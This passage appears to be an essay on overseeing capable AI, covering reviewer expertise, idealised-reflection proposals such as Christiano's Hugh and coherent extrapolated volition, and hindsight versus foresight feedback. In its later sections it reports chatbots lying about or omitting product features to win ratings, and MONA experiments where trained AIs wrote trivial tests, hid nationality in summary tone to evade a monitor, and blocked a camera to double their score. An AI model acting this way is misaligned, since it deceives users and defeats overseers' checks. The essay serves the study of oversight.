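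Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, such as a misread result or an overstated conclusion. The specialists must therefore have misjudged roughly a quarter to a half of the planted errors, depending on how many of the sound claims they judged correctly.

AI agents then challenged the specialists' verdicts and supplied evidence, and the specialists decided whether each challenge was better than the existing explanation. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had reached 90.9%. The specialists had had more time by then, but they also had new evidence and a specific disagreement to settle. No comparison group reconsidered its verdicts unprompted, so we can't tell how much the extra time contributed. I would guess not much, but I base that only on the size of the other effects.

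Extra thought can also make people surer without making them more accurate. Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five options. From the first instalment to the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. The study is small and old, and it gave the judges more information as well as more time, but it points to a real danger for an overseer. A reviewer who has spent a week on a contract will probably defend their verdict more firmly than one who spent an hour, whether or not the verdict is any better.

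### Why the returns diminish

A simple model shows how checking runs out. Suppose a reviewer can recognise a share k of the flaws in a contract, and each hour they find half of the recognisable flaws that remain. After t hours they have found

k × (1 − ½ᵗ)

of all the flaws. Say that a non-expert can recognise 40% of them and an expert 90%:

| Hours of checking | Found by the non-expert | Found by the expert |
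|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 30% | 68% |
| 4 | 38% | 84% |
| 8 | 40% | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. In each extra hour, a reviewer finds half as much as in the hour before. The non-expert never gets past 40%, which the expert passes within the first hour. Checking and reconsidering move a reviewer down the table, but only learning raises k.

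The model also explains why the two main experiments support different conclusions. Anyone who could read had a high k for the stories, but three minutes was too short to make use of it. People from other fields had a low k for GPQA, and half an hour of searching didn't raise it enough.

### What it costs to learn contract law

Suppose an engineer is reviewing the 3,000-page contract for a client. One clause makes the supplier pay £10 million if a delivery is a day late. The engineer checks the figure and the definition of "late" and finds no problem with either. They reread the clause the next morning, and it still looks like excellent protection. A contract lawyer would worry at once, because English and American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the harm. The clause doesn't mention this rule, just as the chemists' conversation doesn't mention chromatography.

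The engineer could find the rule in five minutes if they thought to look for it, but they don't know which clauses have a problem like this. If the contract has 10,000 clauses, spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, and many searches would fail because the engineer wouldn't know what to search for.

Studying the subject first could take less time. Suppose the engineer can learn ordinary contract law in 600 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. Reading the contract takes another 150 hours, so the first verdict takes 750 hours. A lawyer who already knows the law needs only 150. If the engineer then reviews 100 similar contracts, the study time averages six hours per contract.

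Learning a field is therefore worthwhile for a reviewer who will judge one kind of work for years, but much less suitable for training a general-purpose AI, whose work covers many fields. At 600 hours each, learning 50 fields would take 30,000 hours, or 15 working years, before the reviewer could judge any work in the last one. Some fields take far longer than 600 hours, and reviewers would start to forget the first fields they learned. Developers would do better to hire 50 specialists, if they could find them.

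Current models answer GPQA questions well, so an AI tutor might shorten the study. But if the tutor is the model under review, or a closely related one, the engineer may learn its mistakes too. If the tutor wrongly taught that courts always enforce penalties, the engineer would approve the £10 million clause with more confidence than before. The engineer would need a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as a textbook or an exam marked by lawyers, and would still have to put in most of the hours.

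## Would a person who reflected for very long still be the right judge?

An engineer who studies contract law for 600 hours will judge contracts better and presumably still want the same things for the client, but someone who reflects for years on what matters may end up wanting different things. In 2014, Christiano raised this problem with his own proposal. If he thought "for a very long time", the thinking might change his priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

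Suppose Hugh, the overseer whose approval Arthur predicts, reflects for a thousand simulated years and then rates Arthur's actions by standards that today's Hugh would reject. The developers specified this overseer, but it is no longer clear why Arthur should act on his ratings.

### A few hours at a desk

To avoid this, Christiano gives the simple version of Hugh only a few hours, and suggests that he spend them at his desk under normal conditions. A few hours of thought are easier to predict than a few centuries, and they leave Hugh little time to develop strange ideas. Developers can later extend the time in small steps, with increasingly capable assistants helping at each step.

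But a few hours may be too short for the job. The engineer needed 750 hours to study the law and read one contract, so an overseer with an afternoon has to get nearly everything from assistants. Google DeepMind's definition of amplified oversight instead allows unlimited reflection and doesn't limit how far that reflection may change the person.

### One brain and an unlimited computer

Two years before he suggested a few hours, Christiano had gone to the opposite extreme. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal for an AI with mathematical precision. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good indirectly, by describing how to find out. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general idea as a formula:

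U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U. Christiano's version specifies the process of reflection:

1. Data about one person's brain single out a mathematical model of it, H.
2. A second definition, T, gives H an environment with an unlimited computer. H can use it to build a pleasant place to work, simulate colleagues and reflect for as long as necessary.
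3. H eventually outputs a number, which may depend on what the AI does in the real world. The AI acts so as to make the number as high as possible.

The AI doesn't have to run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to define and very hard to compute. An AI might still be able to reason about the result. For example, it could guess that H would give a low number to a world full of torture, because people who know H would guess the same.

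Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, he wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition lets people say precisely what they object to.

Many objections concerned what would happen to H. One commenter thought that a person shut in a box for life with a moral question might answer it wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that H could make the box very comfortable. The commenter answered that H's early choices about the environment would influence all later ones, so the result might be chaotic. Someone who can simulate any companion or pleasure might also put off the question forever.

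Christiano conceded that H would soon notice that the situation was hypothetical, and said that in H's position his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. Wei Dai saw a related danger. If H's values are partly selfish, H may direct the AI to serve the simulated H at the expense of the living person whose brain supplied the data. Even if H reasoned perfectly and kept exactly the same values, the verdict would be wrong for the original person, because "me" would now refer to the simulated H.

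One commenter also raised a practical objection. Suppose developers replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which the data can be recovered only by trying every possibility. The definition would be as exact as before, but the AI could no longer work out from it that H dislikes torture. The commenter doubted that an early AI could do much better with the raw brain data. Christiano answered that the AI could ask people, or use their understanding of each other.

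*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that some of the definition's technical settings are ethical choices. Somebody has to decide whose brain to model, from what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even whether to include hunger is a difficult choice, because hungry people are less charitable, but a capacity for hunger may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer.

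### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), draws on the whole of humanity instead of one person. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI act on these wishes only where they agree.

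The boxes are an easy case because learning one fact hardly changes Fred. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want a superintelligent AI's code to be. Fred would need years of education to answer, and would reject many of his people's beliefs along the way. Different possible versions of him would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those versions as himself.

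Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wish is, for example because it depends on chance events.
- **Muddle** is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until they get it.

Suppose the overseer is an idealised engineer who rejects the £10 million late-delivery clause. If the real engineer would agree after a five-minute explanation of the law on penalties, the distance between them is short. The distance is much longer if the idealised engineer rejects the contract because a century of thought has turned them against private property.

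Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to. He lets an AI go further, but wants it to give much more weight to what our distant future selves would forbid than to what they would ask for. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely.

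A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement is not a simple majority vote either. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* predicts that people would agree on some questions but not others. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

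### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers had worked on similar definitions for decades. Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. The observer is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being.

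Unlike Firth's observer, who is nobody in particular, the idealised judge in Peter Railton's 1986 account is a version of a particular person. Your good is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. The informed version has to give advice because what it wants for itself may be irrelevant to the less informed person. For example, someone who knows a city perfectly has no use for a guidebook but would want a newcomer to have one.

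In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis put more weight on imagination. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. He left open whether all people would then value the same things.

Hugh resembles Railton's adviser because he starts as a particular person with particular values. Google DeepMind's definition refers only to "a human", so it doesn't specify whose values would remain after the reflection.

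### An adviser who has lived every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that accounts like Railton's are unworkable. The writer gwern set out the logic in *Against utilitarianism*. In simplified form it runs:

1. A fully informed adviser must know what every life open to you would be like.
2. Some of this can be learned only by living the life.
3. An adviser who lives the lives one after another, and remembers them, can't experience a life as someone would who had known nothing else.
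4. An adviser who forgets each life before starting the next can do so, but may judge the lives differently at different times, and nothing determines which judgement counts.
5. So there may be no single standpoint from which the adviser can compare all the lives.

A villager may be happy partly because they have never seen a city. An adviser who remembers twenty years in Paris will not experience the village the same way. If the adviser forgets Paris, they will, but they may then prefer the village while living there and Paris while living in Paris.

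Gwern attacks the unstated assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard that no moral theory's judge could meet. The essay also collects replies from later theses. Stephen Campbell argued that the adviser could compare lives roughly, two at a time, as people choose between flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argued that someone can know enough about a life to assess it without having lived it. One commenter suggested that some lives may have no ranking, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

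For most of an overseer's work, the argument fails at its second step. An overseer can see that a court may refuse to enforce a clause without having lived as both a supplier and a client. The argument is stronger when the AI advises someone on whether to have children, since parents and childless people may each misjudge the other life. The overseer could settle for a rough comparison in that case, as Campbell suggests. But rough judgements are riskier in training than in philosophy, because an AI trained to get high ratings will favour answers that its overseer mistakenly rates highly.

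### An adviser who no longer speaks for you

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes two further arguments, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. One concerns the adviser's authority:

1. Something can be good for you only if it connects with what you care about.
2. To understand your options fully, an adviser may need feelings that you lack.
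3. Someone with those feelings may care about different things, and you may not care what they want for you.
4. So the adviser's wishes don't settle what is good for you.

Suppose you freely point out your friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and will probably want you to stop. If you have no empathy yourself, the adviser's wish may not move you. Norlin compares such advice to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

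Rosati's other argument concerns whether such an adviser could exist at all:

1. Some choices are about what sort of person to become.
2. To appreciate each of the resulting lives fully, one has to be that sort of person.
3. An adviser who could appreciate all of them would change so much from one to the next that they had no personality of their own.
4. So the adviser would have no independent standpoint from which to prefer one life.

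Norlin finds that this raises difficult problems but doesn't prove that an ideal adviser is impossible. He also notes that both arguments target advisers who know everything about the options. Even Rosati might accept an adviser who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information by counting a person's ideals among the things that move them now. On this view, a blunt person who wishes they were kinder has a reason of their own to listen to the empathetic adviser.

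Christiano's few hours at a desk fit Norlin's suggestion well, because they leave Hugh's capacities and character much as they were. Full understanding of a far more capable AI's reasons does not fit it well, because a Hugh who could follow everything such an AI knew might have changed so much that he was as unlike the real Hugh as the empathetic adviser is unlike the blunt friend.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone would idealise the judge. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he compares a person's judgement to a watch. We make sure the battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's judgement makes something good, we have no obvious reason to improve the judgement first.

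This objection doesn't apply to questions such as whether a court will enforce a contract clause. The answer doesn't depend on the overseer's opinion, so a better-informed overseer is a better judge. For questions of value, a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that ideal adviser theories are meant to explain what is good, whereas CEV is only meant to provide reliable advice about what to do. But calling advice "reliable" implies that there is something to be right about, and we have no independent way to check whether a thousand years of reflection gives better answers about values than an afternoon.

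### People outside familiar conditions

Even someone who stays recognisably the same person may judge badly in strange surroundings. Wei Dai made this argument in two posts of December 2018, which LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page lists. It starts from a familiar weakness of machine learning:

1. A learned system is reliable only in conditions similar to those it learned from.
2. People acquired their values, through evolution and experience, in a narrow range of conditions.
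3. Powerful AI, or an idealised process of reflection, would put people in very different conditions.
4. So we shouldn't assume that their judgements there would be sensible.

Wei Dai came to think that people may judge sensibly in only a small range of possible situations, and badly outside it. He had previously thought of human errors as similar to software bugs, which show up in rare cases. An AI trying to help could accidentally push people outside the range where they judge sensibly, for instance by giving them new powers faster than their moral views can adapt.

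He illustrates this with a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures have evolved. He asks whether it is acceptable to turn the game off, and whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical copies are running elsewhere. Our gut feelings developed without any such cases. Refusing to turn the game off isn't automatically the safe choice, because it might waste resources that could do more good. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" is hard to apply here, since it isn't obvious which answer counts as "no".

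One commenter took the reverse of Wei Dai's view and thought reflection was the unsafe part, because a grand theory of society might recommend killing a whole class of people, and a gut feeling that this is wrong would be the safeguard. Wei Dai later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other.

Shah pointed out that people can often tell when a situation is unfamiliar and reason about it explicitly, and that such reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning can go wrong for a long time, and that some false arguments may be extremely persuasive. Shah agreed on balance. Christiano also accepted that people behave badly in some situations, but considered it more urgent to build AI that tries to do what its users want. He added that idealised people could choose to have only the experiences they believed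 would improve their views.

### The order of arguments, and where people start

Letting the overseer choose their own experiences works only if they choose well at the beginning. The order of experiences may matter a great deal, because someone who reads a persuasive argument early may interpret everything afterwards in light of it.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Put Hugh's view on some question of value on a scale from 0 to 100. He moves halfway towards any argument within 60 points of his current view and dismisses anything further away. Two arguments, one for 0 and one for 100, take turns forever. His view then approaches these values:

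| Hugh's starting view | If he hears the argument for 0 first | If he hears the argument for 100 first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 70 | 100 | 100 |

If Hugh starts at 50 and hears the argument for 0 first, he moves to 25. The argument for 100 is now 75 points away, so he dismisses it. If he hears the argument for 100 first, he moves to 75 and dismisses the argument for 0. After one round, the two versions of Hugh are 50 points apart, and more reflection drives them further apart. If he averaged the two arguments instead, he would reach 50 from any starting point and in either order. Whether long reflection leads people to agree therefore depends on how they treat arguments they find alien. Nobody has observed a person reflecting for centuries.

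In the model, starting at 30 or 70 determines the outcome regardless of the order. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large, random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. More knowledge and faster thought might bring their values closer together, or might only make each better at pursuing what they already care about.

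### Small steps and parallel overseers

Christiano's gradual extension is meant to catch such changes early, because each overseer has to approve of the next. He wants the overseer to change, because people generally want to become wiser, and he expects their values to stay stable as they do.

But small steps can add up. If each overseer accepts a successor whose view is up to 5 points from their own, then after ten steps the view may have moved 50 points, to a position the first overseer would never have approved. Developers could also fully explain every step to the original overseer and require their consent to it. That would be close to Yudkowsky's test of short distance and would limit the total drift. It would also have stopped Fred the hunter-gatherer from giving up any belief he wasn't yet ready to question.

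Another reply is to use several overseers. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes simulating many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths. Some of these versions sit in a parliament, where they vote and trade. This avoids Sobel's problem of one adviser who must live every life, because each member has to understand only their own. It also makes dependence on order visible. If the six outcomes in the table each had a seat, three members would vote for 0 and three for 100. The average, 50, matches no member's view, so it would be safer to treat the split as evidence that reflection hasn't settled the question. Yudkowsky similarly wants the AI to keep options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable.

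A parliament of simulated versions of the person could be unanimous and still be wrong. If every member notices that they are in a simulation and stops caring about the outside world, they will all agree for the same bad reason. Somebody also has to decide which versions get seats, and whether a version that has reflected for a thousand years gets more votes than one that has reflected for a day.

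Wei Dai suggested combining idealised people with real ones. The AI's ultimate goal would be defined by the conclusions of a group of simulated people living together in a familiar, supportive environment where nobody can manipulate them. Working out those conclusions would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people, as the best available evidence of what the group would conclude. If the real people's values later became corrupted, a more capable AI could stop relying on them and work out the group's conclusions directly. The real people might then protest against decisions based on those conclusions, and the AI would have to judge whether they were protesting because their values were corrupted or because the group no longer represented them.

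## Does judging after the results are known give better judgements?

Hindsight lets an overseer see what an action led to instead of predicting it. For example, an overseer reviewing a new contract can only predict whether a clause will end in a lawsuit, however long they reflect, but five years later they can look up whether it did. Even with hindsight, the overseer has to decide how good the result was and how much of it the AI caused.

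An overseer can get hindsight in three ways:

- **Waiting:** the overseer rates the contract after seeing what really happened.
- **Simulating:** a model generates a plausible outcome, such as a dispute over a late delivery, and the overseer rates the contract in light of it.
- **Predicting the later verdict:** developers train an AI on past actions that people rated once the results were in. The AI then predicts how the overseer will eventually rate the action it is considering now.

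In 2014, Christiano described the third form for Arthur. Hugh could rate any past action, and Arthur would take whichever action it expected Hugh to rate highest later. This lets Arthur act at once, but it learns any mistakes Hugh makes when he looks back.

### Advice that customers regret

The strongest evidence for hindsight comes from an experiment with simulated outcomes. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that give advice. For example, a customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the conversation has to guess how much they will like the television they just chose. The chatbot can influence that guess, so it can earn a better rating by exaggerating.

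Let U be how much the customer actually benefits. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different things:

- immediate feedback: the average of U over what the customer expects after the conversation
- hindsight feedback: the average of U over what the simulator expects

Developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, so the chatbot's claims can't change the predicted result of a purchase. The simulator may be wrong about the television, but the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic.

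The overseer doesn't need to see the whole future either. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step varies by at most R. An overseer who sees only the first N steps can then misjudge the difference between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, two chatbots can differ by up to 10 in total. The largest possible error is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

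Liang and colleagues tested chatbots on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online course advice. In each case the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. The customer had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one option or none. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

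In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution. Buying the one for $1,438 would score 1, and buying the one for $1,860 would score 0.77. A third cost $1,010, but the chatbots had no information about its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that this one had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one for $1,438.

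A large language model played the customer, the simulator and the judge during training. It compared pairs of conversations, either straight away or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. These are the results for one of the shopping chatbots, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Customer's satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
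| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight from a much smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced delighted customers who would have done better to buy nothing. Even a weak simulator removed most of the problem.

The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, with half using each one. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to return the item.

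| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. But this was an easy case for hindsight, because the result was a single fact that participants learned within minutes. The results of a contract can take years to appear, and people may disagree about what caused them. People also took no part in the training itself, although in a separate check on ten scenarios the AI judge always preferred the same store as most people did.

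Hindsight also failed to prevent one kind of deception. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them. A $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model and its racks were adjustable, so the result would not have revealed the omission. An overseer who sees only what happened doesn't learn what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently. Liang and colleagues also tested full hindsight, which includes information about the other options, but that information is seldom available in real life.

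### A good decision that fails

Waiting for real results avoids the simulator's mistakes, but the results may arrive too late. For example, by the time people know how well a new transport system works, the developers will have replaced the AI that designed it.

Results also depend on luck. Suppose a client needs parts by 1 June, and two suppliers charge the same price. Supplier A has a 90% chance of delivering on time and supplier B has a 60% chance. The AI recommends A, and A is late. An overseer who rates recommendations by their results gives this one 0, although it was correct and the AI should make it again next time. If the AI had recommended B and B had happened to deliver on time, the overseer would have given that recommendation 1.

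Over 100 such decisions, A would earn about 90 points and B about 60, so luck matters much less when the same choice comes up often. But a company may negotiate only one merger in ten years, and one result is weak evidence of how good the advice was.

Luck can also hide bad decisions. An AI that drives across 50 bridges, each with a separate 1% chance of collapse, has a 61% chance of crossing them all safely. If it does, an overseer who rates only the results will give its reckless driving 50 good ratings.

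### Can people set the result aside?

The overseer could try to allow for luck by rating the decision on what the AI knew at the time, which was one of Christiano's remedies in the bridge example. But people find it hard to rate decisions this way even when they know the odds.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the same odds in both versions, and Baron and Hershey had told them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

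This is called outcome bias. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 or so who said it shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

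A related problem is hindsight bias. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that people who knew how an event had turned out considered that outcome more likely, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* describes a typical experiment about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups of students each learned of a different supposed outcome, and a fifth learned of none. All five had to say what probabilities they would have given the four possible outcomes in advance.

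An overseer with both biases would judge a failed decision too harshly for two reasons. They would overestimate how predictable the failure was, and they would mark the decision down for failing even if they estimated the odds correctly.

The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed, even though the effect is well known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study and two failed ones. The successful one tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). One of the failed ones, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12.

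Larger reviews suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, found a similar effect across 122 studies, with a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

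People may also be able to correct for hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome put its probability at 59% on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias.

Outcome bias looks like the greater danger for an overseer, because it appears even when the judge knows the right probabilities. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which people showed less outcome bias if they first considered what the decision-maker had intended. An overseer could therefore read the AI's reasons and rate the decision before learning the result, then explain any later change to the rating.

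Ignoring results would be a mistake too. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about what the decision-maker knew. The students in their experiments had all the relevant information, but the overseer of a capable AI often doesn't. If a supplier goes bankrupt a week after the AI recommended it, the overseer has good reason to check whether the AI had seen warning signs and left them out of its recommendation.

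### Results that the AI can arrange

Bad luck doesn't depend on how the overseer rates the AI, but an AI trained on results may learn to stage them by showing the overseer a success that didn't happen. For example, a thief might steal a diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the security camera. Waiting to judge doesn't help if the photograph is still there when the overseer looks, and an AI that predicts the overseer's later verdict will predict a good one.

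Christiano proposes instead that the overseer reward an action only if they can see for themselves, in advance, why it should turn out well. If the overseer doesn't understand why anyone would put a photograph in front of a camera, the AI gets no reward for doing it, however good the camera's image looks afterwards.

This protection has a drawback, which Christiano acknowledged in an exchange with Wei Dai about reward design. An AI trained on historical data may be able to predict that an action will work when its overseer can't. The foresight rule doesn't reward the AI for using that knowledge, so it may lose to AIs whose developers reward results.

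Christiano also acknowledged that an overseer sometimes expects an action to work because similar actions have worked before. He thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out, but accepted that it brings back the risks of hindsight.

Wei Dai doubted that even a person acting alone could avoid those risks. Suppose someone protects a computer network with an imperfect attack detector and tries many defences. One of them happens to stop the detector from reporting attacks, though the attacks continue. The person concludes that this defence works and uses it everywhere. Selecting what seemed to work had the same effect as deliberately staging the results. The example suggests that an overseer who relies on experience doesn't always understand why their own decisions work.

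### MONA: looking one step ahead

Google DeepMind researchers turned the foresight rule into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared it with ordinary trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning). For each step, the AI learns to maximise:

- ordinary training: the reward for this step + the expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: the reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

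The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Under ordinary training, an AI can gain from blocking a camera if that earns it more reward later. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count towards the earlier step, so the AI gains from blocking the camera only if the overseer approves of it at the time.

The researchers tested both methods on three tasks in which an AI could stage its results:

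| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so easy that bad programs passed | Better tests, and programs that worked more often |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hid the nationality in their wording | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
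| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | The AI blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks to score twice | The AI pushed in one block |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the AI soon avoided mentioning it. But the tone of its summaries began to vary with nationality. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". The AI then based its decision partly on the tone. Its results looked excellent, and an overseer who judged by them would have rewarded it.

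The most direct evidence against hindsight comes from a variation on this task that kept MONA's one-step training but based approval on results. A second, unchanging model made the loan decision from each summary, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The AI went back to hiding nationality in the tone, this time to influence the second model. One-step training was therefore not enough by itself, and approval also had to be independent of the outcome.

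The programming result needs more caution. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan that the AI grader was supposed to check only whether the tests were correct, but probably also rewarded thorough ones. He thinks this is the main reason MONA didn't produce trivial tests. Both methods used the same grader, so the comparison is fair, but MONA may have worked only because the grader could roughly recognise a good test.

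### What foresight gives up

An overseer who approves only what they understand may reject brilliant ideas. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the drawback. Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow the idea. Lindner agreed that a team of experts who debated the move might have approved of it. An AI trained this way could therefore still surpass its overseer, though nobody in the interview knew of an experiment that had measured by how much. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to see how much stronger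 than the amateur it became.

Foresight can also fail if the AI misleads the overseer within a single step. In the programming task, the AI sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. MONA doesn't prevent this, so the researchers penalised long programs to discourage it. They argue that tricks confined to one step are usually easier to detect, but developers have to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

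The researcher Richard Ngo raised a subtler objection, which Filan put to Lindner. Foresight can be dangerous when an overseer can predict that an AI will succeed but not how. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and predicts a bestseller, but doesn't notice that the book will be propaganda for AI. They approve, though they would have had no reason to if they had foreseen nothing, and would have objected if they had foreseen the propaganda. Lindner expects this to be uncommon, but agreed that it could happen if the overseer relied on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Some traders might spot the trick, bet on the AI's success and have no reason to tell anyone.

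Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of deciding on approval, starting with the safest:

1. The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts whether it would help if the AI carried on.
3. Better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, make the prediction.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result.
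5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The overseer waits for the real result, which amounts to ordinary training.

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. The shopping experiment is closest to the fourth, because the simulated customer made the purchase and then saw how it turned out. The risk at that level is that the AI steers the person towards a choice that will look good afterwards, as it did with the $950 dishwasher.

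Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, which an AI can carry out in a single step. For AI far more capable than people, they would still use foresight and rely on other methods, such as scalable oversight, to catch deception within a step. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually notice and correct those systems' tricks.

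### Which results can an overseer trust?

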